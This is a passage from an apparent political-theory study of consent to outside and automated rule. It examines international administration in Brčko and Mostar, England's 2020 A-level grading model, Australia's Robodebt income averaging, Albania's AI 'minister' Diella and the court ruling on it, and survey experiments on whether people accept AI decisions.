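The case also exposes a difficulty for input-based theories. Before the District existed, Serb parties dominated Brčko's elected municipal assembly. But the voters in the town were nearly all Serbs because soldiers had expelled everybody else. Respecting that majority would have rewarded the expulsion. A theory that bases authority on the people's choice needs a prior account of who the people are, and in Brčko an outsider had to settle that before an election could confer much authority.

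This evidence shows that resistance fell, but not that people approved of outside rule. Kosovo's surveys, by contrast, measured satisfaction directly. Brčko's people also gained a growing share in government, first through appointed local politicians and then through elected ones, so the effects of good results and local participation are hard to separate. Displaced Serbs who strongly objected to the new arrangement could also move to Republika Srpska, a few kilometres away.

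In May 2012 the Steering Board decided to suspend supervision, and the supervisor stopped using his powers that August. The District's elected institutions have run it since then. Their survival is better evidence for the reforms than anything that happened under supervision, because officials no longer took daily orders from a supervisor. But local politicians know that the supervisor's powers could return, because the board only suspended them. The tribunal also still exists, and Louis Crishock now holds the title of supervisor, which has been combined with the post of Principal Deputy High Representative since 2007.

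### Which explanation fits?

The European Union's administration of Mostar, a city divided between Croats and Bosniaks, helps to test the usual explanations for why some outside rule meets less resistance. *Transitional Administrations in former Yugoslavia* (Reichel 2000) compares it with the other two. Both of Mostar's mayors had signed the agreement that set up the administration, it covered only one city, and its mandate could last no more than two years. It still disappointed its sponsors, and in February 1996 a Croat crowd attacked the car of the EU administrator, Hans Koschnick, because of his plan for the city's districts.

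| Possible explanation | Eastern Slavonia | Brčko | Mostar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | Peace and disarmament, but a stagnant economy | Returns, shared institutions and higher pay | Rebuilding, but a divided city |
| Prior agreement | Yes, under threat of attack | To arbitration, not to its result | Yes |
| Narrow task | One clear aim, many functions | No, nearly all of local government | No |
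| Clear end | Two years at most | No date | Two years at most |
| Small size | About 130,000 people | About 80,000 people | One city |
| Credible force | About 5,000 troops and NATO aircraft | NATO troops nearby and the threat of transfer | Weak |

Brčko shows that two of these conditions are not necessary, because resistance fell there even though the supervisor had an exceptionally broad task and no leaving date. Eastern Slavonia shows that resistance can stay low without prosperity, though its people did get peace, which may be the result they cared about most. Reichel similarly found that higher living standards do not necessarily restore trust between former enemies, and that aid cannot buy cooperation from parties whose interests conflict with the mandate.

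Eastern Slavonia and Brčko both had prior agreement, small size and credible force in some form, so comparing them cannot show which of the three mattered. Outside rule failed in Mostar, which had the agreement and the small size but not the force. Force is therefore the most likely difference, though one case cannot prove it. A settled political future may also matter. The International Peace Institute's *Kosovo in limbo* argues that an unclear final status makes every part of such a mission harder. Eastern Slavonia's future was settled from the start and Brčko's from 1999, whereas Mostar's Croats could still hope for a city of their own. But East Timor's future was also settled, and its leaders still turned against the UN within months.

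Fear of the alternative may explain the low resistance as much as any factor in the table. Eastern Slavonia's Serbs preferred Klein to the Croatian government, and each side in Brčko preferred the supervisor to losing the District to its rival, as the tribunal had threatened. People can tolerate an outsider out of fear without believing he has any right to rule them. Their support is then likely to end when the danger does, however well he governs.

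## English exam grades and Australian welfare debts set by algorithm

England's exam grades of August 2020 and Australia's welfare debts of 2015–2019 both came from fixed formulas that predate today's AI models. In both cases, now concluded, an automated decision system performed a governing function and lost public consent. Hostility to foreigners complicates the evidence from the territorial administrations, but it can't explain the loss of consent here, because the officials who ran these systems were compatriots who answered to elected ministers.

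### How the grading model worked

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. English students take A levels at about 18, and universities admit them largely on the results, so they still needed grades. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding the exams with social distancing. Williamson instead directed Ofqual to arrange calculated grades, with a distribution similar to earlier years.

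For each student in each subject, schools sent the exam boards an estimate of the grade the student would most likely have achieved and the student's rank in the class. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the regulator trusted the rankings more because teachers are good at judging which of two students is stronger but tend to be generous with grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' grade estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. In 2020, using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%.

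In larger classes the model therefore ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rankings. It started with the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them according to how this year's students had done at GCSE, the exams taken at about 16, compared with their predecessors. For each grade, the calculation was:

predicted share = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in the past)

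The expected shares came from national data on how students with similar GCSE results usually do at A level. The factor r reduced the adjustment when some students' earlier results were missing.

Ofqual's example is a class of 35 at a school where 42.7% of earlier students had achieved a B or better. Based on national patterns, 43.7% of this year's class would be expected to do so, compared with 38.3% of the earlier students. With r at 0.89, the prediction is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%. That is closest to 17 of the 35 students, so the top 17 in the teacher's ranking get at least a B. Repeating this for every grade gives the results below.

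| Grade | Earlier students, 2017–2019 | Students in 2020 | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 11 | 5 | 4–8 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 9–17 |
| C | 28 | 11 | 18–28 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 29–32 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 33–34 |
| Ungraded | 4 | 1 | 35 |

Four of the 89 earlier students had failed, so the formula allots this class one failure, and the student in last place fails whatever grade the teacher expected. These grades were provisional. The exam boards then shifted the grade boundaries in each subject to bring national totals close to a prediction, which could raise or lower the grades of students near a boundary.

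### The aims it met

The model did well by its official aims. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points on 2019, whereas the teachers' grades would have raised it by about ten points more. The combinations of three grades that universities look at were almost as common as in earlier years. The gaps between boys and girls, between ethnic groups, and between richer and poorer students changed little. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's.

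Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model left 58.7% as the teacher had assessed them, raised 2.2% and lowered 39.1%. It lowered about 281,000 grades in all, some 25,000 of them by two grades or more, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data, comparing its predictions with real exam results. The model predicted the exact grade for 68% of students in history, 61% in mathematics and 27% in Italian. Ofqual assumed in these tests that teachers had ranked their students perfectly, so accuracy in 2020 was probably lower. Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking is also inconsistent, because a senior examiner would sometimes give a script a different grade, and that its accuracy fell in a similar range to the model's. But in a normal year a student who doubts a mark can ask for a review of her exam script, which was impossible in 2020 because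 students had not sat the exams.

### Accuracy in aggregate and justice to an individual

In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. In a normal year, about 200 would do badly on the day and get a B. The model reproduced that total by selecting in advance which students would get the Bs.

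Extending his example shows that a method can get the total number of As right and still get more individual grades wrong than a method that awards too many. If nothing distinguishes the students, 160 of the 200 marked down would have got an A in the exam, and 160 of the 800 given an A would have missed it. The total would be right, but 320 grades would be wrong. Giving all 1,000 students an A would have inflated the total but produced only 200 wrong grades, all in the students' favour. Real rankings contain some information about who is more likely to slip, so the model did better than random selection would have.

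Treating an individual justly requires more than accuracy. An insurer may charge young men more because, as a group, they have more accidents. But a court can't convict one of them of dangerous driving on the same statistics, however reliable, because the charge concerns what he did. A grade is more like a verdict than a premium because it is supposed to reflect what a student has shown she can do, and other people's exam results from 2017 are weak grounds for judging that.

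Several of Ofqual's choices were reasonable for schools in general but hard on particular students. It gave no credit for a school's improvement, because only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national trend at GCSE in both 2015 and 2016. As a result, a student at one of the few steadily improving schools would be graded on its worse years. Ofqual also worried about bright students at schools with poor past results. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be roughly 1,400 at A level. He said nobody could tell in advance which of these grades needed changing, so Ofqual left them to the appeals process.

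### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades when there were few students. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in the current class and the number in earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Students received their teachers' grades if this mean was below 5, grades from the model alone if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. For example, a class of 6 with 18 earlier students has a harmonic mean of 9, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 60%.

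Teachers tended to grade generously, which helped students in small classes, and private schools have many small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools but by only 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual could have kept the national total down by grading large classes more harshly, but it thought this would punish their students for other schools' generosity.

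One MP asked how anybody could have expected the public to support such a rule. Taylor answered that the model had reduced private schools' advantage, because unadjusted teachers' grades would have favoured them more. Private schools could have gained most compared with 2019 and still have done worse than they would have under the teachers' grades. There was a similar dispute over the effect on poorer students. At C and above, the teachers' grades and the model's differed by 10.4 percentage points for poorer students and 8.3 for richer ones. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's head of research, replied that the final grades were what mattered, and that the gaps between groups in those grades had hardly changed.

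### Withdrawal in four days

Scotland abandoned a similar system on 11 August, two days before English students received their A-level results. Williamson responded by promising that students could appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice papers that schools set and mark themselves. Ofqual doubted that it could lawfully allow this, because mock exams varied so much, but it published rules for such appeals at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. According to Taylor, Williamson's office had approved them. Williamson phoned that evening to object, Ofqual's board met at about ten, and Ofqual withdrew the rules the same night.

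By Sunday evening Ofqual had concluded that using teachers' grades was the only orderly solution. The government announced the switch to teachers' grades on Monday 17 August, four days after the model's A-level grades took effect. Dickens reported in *Results fiasco Ofqual extremely sorry for creating real anguish* that students could keep their calculated grade if it was higher than their teacher's.

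### Did people reject the errors or the method?

In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) blamed errors, saying that the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could put right. There certainly were errors, but without an exam, no student could know that her grade was wrong, only that it was lower than the one her teachers had given her. The government then replaced the model's grades with teachers' grades, which Ofqual considered implausibly high overall. People concerned mainly with national accuracy should have objected even more to the teachers' grades.

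Some people objected before they knew the results, which is better evidence that they objected to the method. An email published by Schools Week (2021) warned that students would be judged on their schools' earlier results and "not on individual merit". Judging students this way was one of several failures of throughput legitimacy. Students also had little chance to contest their grades. Ofqual told teachers not to disclose grades or rankings before results came out, and it expected schools to submit the appeals. Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee, noted that the MPs had asked on 7 July for the model to be published immediately. Ofqual did not publish the details until results day. Disappointed students could sit an exam in the autumn, but by then many would have lost their university places.

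Self-interest is a simpler explanation. The change of policy gave each student the better of two grades, so its popularity is weak evidence of anyone's principles. But every year many students do worse in their exams than their teachers predicted, and the exam system survives, so disappointment alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people withdraw their consent.

Taylor concluded that the public will not trust a grading process unless students can affect the result by showing what they can do. This can't fully explain the anger at the model, because people accepted the teachers' grades even though students sat no exam for those either. Teachers, however, had seen each student's own work, whereas the model used the school's record. The use of other people's results is therefore a more likely cause of the anger than the missing exam, although it is impossible to be sure because the teachers'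 grades were also higher.

He also argued that a better algorithm would not have helped, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar models. As head of the body that designed England's model, he had an interest in making this argument. The four withdrawals are also not independent evidence. According to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*, the Welsh education minister changed course "given decisions elsewhere" while still defending the strengths of the Welsh system, which had lowered more than 40% of teachers' grades.

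Ofqual had sought consent in advance through a consultation, in which 89% of respondents supported the aims of the adjustment and 54% supported giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades. Arguably, people judge a rule most fairly before they know whether they will lose by it, but these respondents had approved only aims and a general approach, as Ofqual had yet to publish the finished model. Taylor concluded that people easily believe a policy is fair overall and change their minds once they feel its effect on an individual. Experiments that vary the result and the procedure separately can test this better than the events of a single chaotic week.

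### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to 2010–11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the Department of Human Services devised the scheme and the minister for social services put it forward in the 2015 budget. Computers compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with tax office records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the scheme often had only an annual figure from the tax office. It divided that figure evenly across the year, a method known as income averaging.

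Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she has no income while she is claiming.

| Period | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None |
| Unemployed, 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | Claimed |

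Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed, or A$13,000 in all. The scheme would recalculate her benefits and demand back the difference, although she had been entitled to every payment. The annual total is correct, and the error comes entirely from spreading it evenly across the year. Averaging works for people with a steady income, but people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have one.

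A government that says someone owes it money normally has to show that the debt exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof. Centrelink asked people to explain the discrepancy between the two sets of records, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce the evidence, Centrelink could rely on the averaged figure. A casual worker whose employer had since closed might have had no way to disprove it.

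Between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of about A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that replaced the one responsible for the scheme, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

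Victims told the inquiry they were afraid when the notices arrived and debt collectors contacted them. Frightened people may pay a debt they don't believe they owe, so the money recovered is not evidence of public consent.

### From the first complaints to compensation

By the end of 2016 the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government kept it going for almost three more years. People could challenge their debts before a tribunal, and some succeeded. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt and left the formula in place, so the software repeated the same mistake in other cases.

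In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought over one such debt. With both sides' agreement, the court declared that averaged income had not given officials a sufficient basis to decide that she owed the money. That month, the government also stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022. It heard 115 witnesses over 46 days, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

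Holmes's report of July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that she also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which were supposed to provide outside oversight. A sealed chapter recommended that the authorities consider civil action or prosecution against several people not named in the published report.

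The government had agreed a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. Holmes advised against a separate compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex, and suggested raising welfare payments instead. Some welfare advocates welcomed the higher payments, but at least one group told SBS that victims still needed compensation. Claimants later sought to reopen the settlement because of evidence from the inquiry. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

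### Why the exam model is the harder case

An outcome-based theory easily explains why Robodebt lost legitimacy. The scheme demanded money that people didn't owe, frightened many of them and cost the government a great deal of money. On Raz's account, obeying a false demand for payment doesn't help anyone act better on their own reasons. An input-based theory also explains the loss. Elected ministers had adopted the scheme, but elected legislators had passed the benefit rules, and ministers had no authority to replace those rules with an average. Because income averaging made the debts both inaccurate and unlawful, we can't tell from this case which defect did more to destroy consent.

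Robodebt was far less accurate than its designers assumed and did greater harm than the exam model, yet it ran for more than four years. This was probably because its victims were scattered, often poor, and received their letters one at a time, so many could believe the mistake was their own. England's students all got their results on the same morning, with parents and teachers ready to complain and university places at stake within days. How quickly a government abandons a system may therefore depend more on the political influence of the people harmed than on how badly they were treated.

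The exam model is a harder case for an outcome-based theory because it largely achieved what the government had asked for. A defender of the theory can reply that what matters to a student is her own grade, and that the model did poorly on individual grades. This reply has force because Raz himself asks whether an authority serves each person subject to it, so success on average would not satisfy him. But the reply abandons the measures governments usually use to judge automation, such as total error and differences between groups. The teachers' grades were also not clearly more accurate for individuals, if only about half of such estimates are normally right. The theory therefore has trouble explaining why people accepted the teachers' imperfect grades and rejected the model's, unless they simply wanted the higher ones.

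The remedies would also have been different. The Australian government could have obtained pay records for each fortnight, accepted the burden of proving each debt, and recovered genuine overpayments lawfully, probably with much less protest. Better data would not have fixed Ofqual's model in the same way, because even a perfect forecast of the number of failures in a class would still have given the student ranked 35th a failing grade in an exam she never sat.

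## Albania's AI minister, 2025–2026

Diella, an AI system, has held the title of minister in Albania since September 2025, but there is no public evidence that it has decided any public contracts. By contrast, England's exam model and Australia's Robodebt decided hundreds of thousands of cases without being called officials.

### From help desk to cabinet

Diella, whose name means "sun", went online on 19 January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians request official documents and other state services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). It appears on screen as a smiling woman in traditional dress. The actor Anila Bisha later sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the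 virtual minister without permission. The government denies the allegation.

That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet as a member "not present physically", AP reported. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) says its task is to oversee all public procurement, meaning everything the state buys from private companies. President Bajram Begaj formalized the arrangement in two decrees. The first, on 12 September, appointed Rama and made him responsible for the virtual minister. The second, three days later, appointed the rest of the cabinet and included a sentence about Diella. When Rama presented the cabinet, including Diella, to parliament, opposition members banged their fists on their desks and shouted over him until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

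### What Diella decides

The Albanian government's published figures on Diella cover help-desk work. The government counts 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents that carried Diella's digital seal. A seal marks a document as genuine but does not determine who is entitled to it. The figures show that people used the portal heavily, but they do not measure how often its answers were right, and they do not cover tenders.

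A month after the appointment, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the same avatar was still giving simple answers on the portal. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August Rama was still saying that Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). An undated government announcement, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of autumn the following year, probably 2027, for bringing AI into procurement.

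As far as outsiders can tell, officials still decide what to buy, write the requirements and choose the winner. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable but hasn't fully explained how it will oversee tenders. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* expected Diella to have some part in selecting bids, but noted that the government had not published how the software would work. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for openness in public buying, complained of "very little transparency around what exactly the AI is presenting", in remarks quoted by DESIblitz.

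The government has apparently published no performance data comparing procurement before and after Diella took part. It could easily define useful measures, such as how many companies bid for each contract, how far prices differed from market prices and how many appeals succeeded.

### The argument that a machine takes no bribes

Rama justifies Diella by the results he expects from it. Unlike an official who evaluates bids, software can't take cash, favour a relative or give in to a threat, so Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

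Albanians had good reason to want this. UNDP's *Presentation of “Trust in Governance 2023” Opinion Poll Findings* reports that 81.5% of respondents considered grand corruption widespread and 62.8% had no confidence in its prosecution. If officials are as corrupt as respondents believed, even a mediocre system could improve on them by being free of corruption. It might then pass Raz's test, since officials, who owe it to the public to award contracts fairly, would do so better by following its ranking of bids than by trusting their own judgment.

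Although software can't be bribed, the tenders it runs can still be corrupt, because the people around it can take bribes. If a hospital needs a scanner, one supplier could pay an official to write a requirement that only its own model meets. A program that scores every bid correctly would then give that supplier the contract. Another official could lose a rival's documents, or split the purchase into pieces too small for the program to check. Whoever controls the program's settings also becomes well worth bribing, since one change there could affect every tender in the country.

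A more modest version of Rama's argument still holds despite this objection. Software can compare thousands of tenders and flag when the same two firms always bid against each other, or when one office keeps writing requirements that only one supplier can meet. It can also log each change to its settings, so that tampering leaves a trace. Corruption would still be possible, but it would be easier to detect, provided that somebody independent can read the logs.

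A system that takes no bribes can still be inaccurate, as Robodebt's software was when it produced false debts for years. Raz also required that people be able to know whether an authority serves them, and Albanians cannot know this about Diella without a record of its work. For now, Diella's authority would rest on a promise of results, as the early authority of the missions in Kosovo and East Timor did, though those missions were already governing.

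### The objection from the constitution

Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any statute. They said this intruded on the powers of other state bodies and bypassed the constitutional safeguards for appointing ministers. Their objections concerned the legal basis of the appointment rather than Diella's honesty, so a perfect record on tenders would not have answered them.

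The government replied partly through the avatar, which told parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). In a line that someone presumably wrote for it, the avatar added that being called unconstitutional had hurt. But the deputies' argument would apply equally to a human whom the president had named to a post that no law provided for.

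Rama offered a better answer when he gave Diella the floor. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he explained that the decree made Diella part of his own responsibilities. On that view, no power had gone to a machine, because an elected politician answered for Diella. This weakens the constitutional objection, but it also means Diella is a minister in little more than name.

### The ruling of 8 October 2026

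The Constitutional Court considered the case based on the documents on 26 May 2026 and announced its decision on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement. The judges first noted that they had never considered a question about AI before. They then derived a principle from the rule of law that the use of AI cannot change who exercises public powers, or who is responsible and accountable for them. Under this principle, a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

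The Court can hear only the kinds of case that Article 131 of the constitution lists, so this was not necessarily a victory for the deputies. The Court considered three of those kinds.

| Kind of case | What it requires | Why this case did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a normative act | A rule of general effect | The clauses affected only the prime minister as an individual and created no new powers or structures |
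| Dispute over powers between state bodies | An applicant who is party to the dispute or directly harmed by it | The deputies were neither |
| Eligibility, conflicting posts or appointment of an office-holder | An actual constitutional office-holder | Diella was not one, whatever the decrees called it |

The Court added that a conflict between state bodies can exist even if those bodies deny it. The president and the prime minister could not have defeated such a case just by agreeing with each other. But these deputies lacked standing to bring one. A majority of the judges rejected the request, and the decrees stayed in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

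The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's description of the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity and no rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it. It also had no ministry behind it, since it had no organisation, no property and no legal liability for what it did. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented because they thought the Court should have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

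### Why the decrees survived and the AI gained nothing

The Court let the decrees stand because it read them as doing very little. They gave Diella a title and made Rama responsible for the system, but on the Court's reading they transferred no authority to it, so there was nothing to annul. Rama kept his minister in name, and the deputies lost the case but got a clear statement of the principle behind it.

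The Albanian judges said what power an AI could not have, but would not review the decrees that had named one a minister. This is nearly the reverse of the Bosnian border-service case, in which the judges reviewed the High Representative's law but not his power to make it. The two dissents show that the Albanian court could have decided otherwise.

If Diella ranks bids in future, the principle implies that an award will be valid only if a body with legal power to award contracts makes it. A losing bidder would then challenge that body's decision. But the announced reasoning doesn't settle how far the body may rely on the ranking, or whether it could approve every recommendation unread. The Court also described Diella as a tool for processing data in procurement, although most of that work was still to come under the government's timetable, so the judges had no actual tender to consider.

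A constitutional court can settle who holds power under Albanian law, but not whether Albanians ought to accept a tender run by software. The ruling gives neither side much support on that second question. Someone who judges authority by results could accept the whole ruling and ask parliament to pass a statute.

### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times. The operation covered eight people. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that the two alleged leaders escaped arrest.

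Press reports often blur the different stages the accusations had reached. In January 2026 *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, a New York Times story by Jakes, brought the case to an international audience. Koha's summary of the story noted that prosecutors had not yet formally charged the two officials, and that Rama had said "we have to wait and see". Information about the case's later status comes from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. IntelliNews summarised that investigation in August.

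| Claim | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The director and deputy broke procurement rules and cooperated with a criminal organisation | Charged, not indicted |
| Two owners of technology companies took part in the scheme | Charged, not indicted |
| The director received €200,000, some of it as banknotes in wine boxes | Prosecutors' suspicion |
| Someone kidnapped an entrepreneur and threatened to kill him so that he would drop appeals over AKSHI tenders | Prosecutors' suspicion |
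| Someone rigged the work on Diella itself | Not among the suspect tenders |

The sum in the third row comes from Alfapress' *“Wine boxes” filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes*, which repeats the prosecutors' phrase "reasonable suspicions". The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. A seizure order preserves assets during an investigation but doesn't prove guilt, and no court had convicted anybody. Tirana Times also reports unusually high profits at companies that won AKSHI contracts. Rigged tenders could explain those profits, but a firm with rare skills and few competitors could also earn them honestly.

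The case undermines the claim that Diella is incorruptible, although it doesn't show that Diella is corrupt and the accused may be innocent. The claim covers only the software, and the software depends on AKSHI, the agency that oversees it and runs much of the state's digital infrastructure. If the charges are true, the people in the best position to alter Diella were corrupt. Albanians will rely on prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges to establish whether they are true, and these are the kind of fallible people whom an incorruptible machine was supposed to make less necessary. Human investigators, with powers to search premises and seize accounts, also uncovered the alleged scheme.

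The alleged kidnapping is also relevant to the argument because bidders can be threatened even though, as Rama said, a program cannot. If a company withdraws its appeal out of fear, software that has access only to the remaining documents will process the tender as undisputed.

### What Albanians think, and the plans for 2027

No pollster appears to have published a survey of what Albanians think of Diella. Social Europe's *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* claims that many see the appointment as another empty gesture from a government they distrust. The Lowy Institute suggests that it evoked pride among many people abroad but felt remote to Albanians at home, particularly in rural areas with poor internet access. Both are commentators' impressions. The UNDP survey predates Diella, and people who distrust officials might either welcome a machine or assume that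 the same officials will control it. Heavy use of the portal isn't a sign of consent either, since people who need a certificate will use it whatever they think of the avatar.

The government's ambitions have meanwhile grown. At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, Rama said he was aiming for public procurement carried out entirely by AI (24 Orë, *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*). Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that on 17 November he presented a new centralised purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk. *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kiko, 2026) describes Diella's part as helping businesses. A second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", is to join it soon, according to *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026). Flagging risks and answering companies' questions are advisory tasks, which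 fall far short of the procurement without officials that Rama had described a week earlier.

Binding rules were slower to arrive. In December 2025, the Albanian Helsinki Committee and a partner organisation (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025) found that the existing instruments offered technical guidance on AI but set no clear legal duties and provided no mechanism for oversight, liability or assessing human rights effects. The Albanian Government's *Projektligj për inteligjenćen artificiale*, a draft law that went to public consultation, would align Albania with the European Union's AI Act.

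Even if tenders become less corrupt under the new system, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed. Central purchasing takes decisions away from local offices, businesses are to learn earlier what the state needs, and the UN's procurement agency has agreed to advise the central buyer for six months. Any of these changes could reduce corruption without Diella. A fair trial would involve introducing the software for some kinds of purchase before others and publishing the results for both.

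## Experiments on whether people accept decisions made by AI

English students who objected to the exam model were also objecting to lower grades, so their anger doesn't show how much they minded the method. A survey experiment can separate causes like these. Suppose researchers want to know why people object when software refuses a family's application for help with the rent. They write eight versions of the story, varying whether an official or software decides, whether the family gets the money, and whether the family can appeal. Each respondent reads one version, chosen at random, and rates how legitimate the decision was. With enough respondents, the groups differ on average only in what they read. If the software versions get lower ratings, the choice of decider must be the reason, because the family gets the money equally often whether software or an official decides.

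The design can also show whether the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a right of appeal might matter much more to a family that was refused money than to one that received it. The gap in ratings between the appeal and no-appeal versions would then be bigger after a refusal. These ratings measure only descriptive legitimacy.

### Who has the last word

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) built on an experiment about the European Union's budget that Starke and Lünich ran in April 2019. The 572 participants, all members of a German volunteer panel, saw the same pie chart of EU spending. One group read that politicians had decided the budget, another that an algorithm had decided it alone, and a third that an algorithm had proposed it and politicians had passed it.

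The later experiment, run in summer 2022, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and the regional authority made the final decision in both versions. The table shows how far ratings of each arrangement fell below those of the all-human one, on a five-point scale.

| What people rated | Budget: algorithm alone | Budget: algorithm proposes, politicians decide | Wind: AI proposes, officials decide |
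|---|---|---|---|
| Input: could people like me influence it? | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Throughput: was the process fair and appropriate? | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Output: will it achieve its goals? | −0.22 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Output: do I accept the decision? | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Starke and Lünich expected people to rate the algorithm higher than the politicians on output legitimacy, but people rated it lower. Everyone saw the same budget, so the difference came from who had produced it.

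Giving politicians the final say removed the algorithm's disadvantage on every measure except input. The politicians' own input rating was only 1.90 out of 5, so the algorithm was rated below a process that few respondents thought they could influence. The sample also limits the finding, because panel members were unpaid volunteers and about 59% had a university-level education.

In the wind experiment, respondents may have given AI a lower input rating mainly because they liked the citizens' council it was compared with. Such councils are not a routine part of German planning. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this and think the gap might be smaller if AI were compared with ordinary planning procedures. Half the respondents also read a minister's statement presenting energy as a matter of national security, but it didn't make them any more willing to accept AI.

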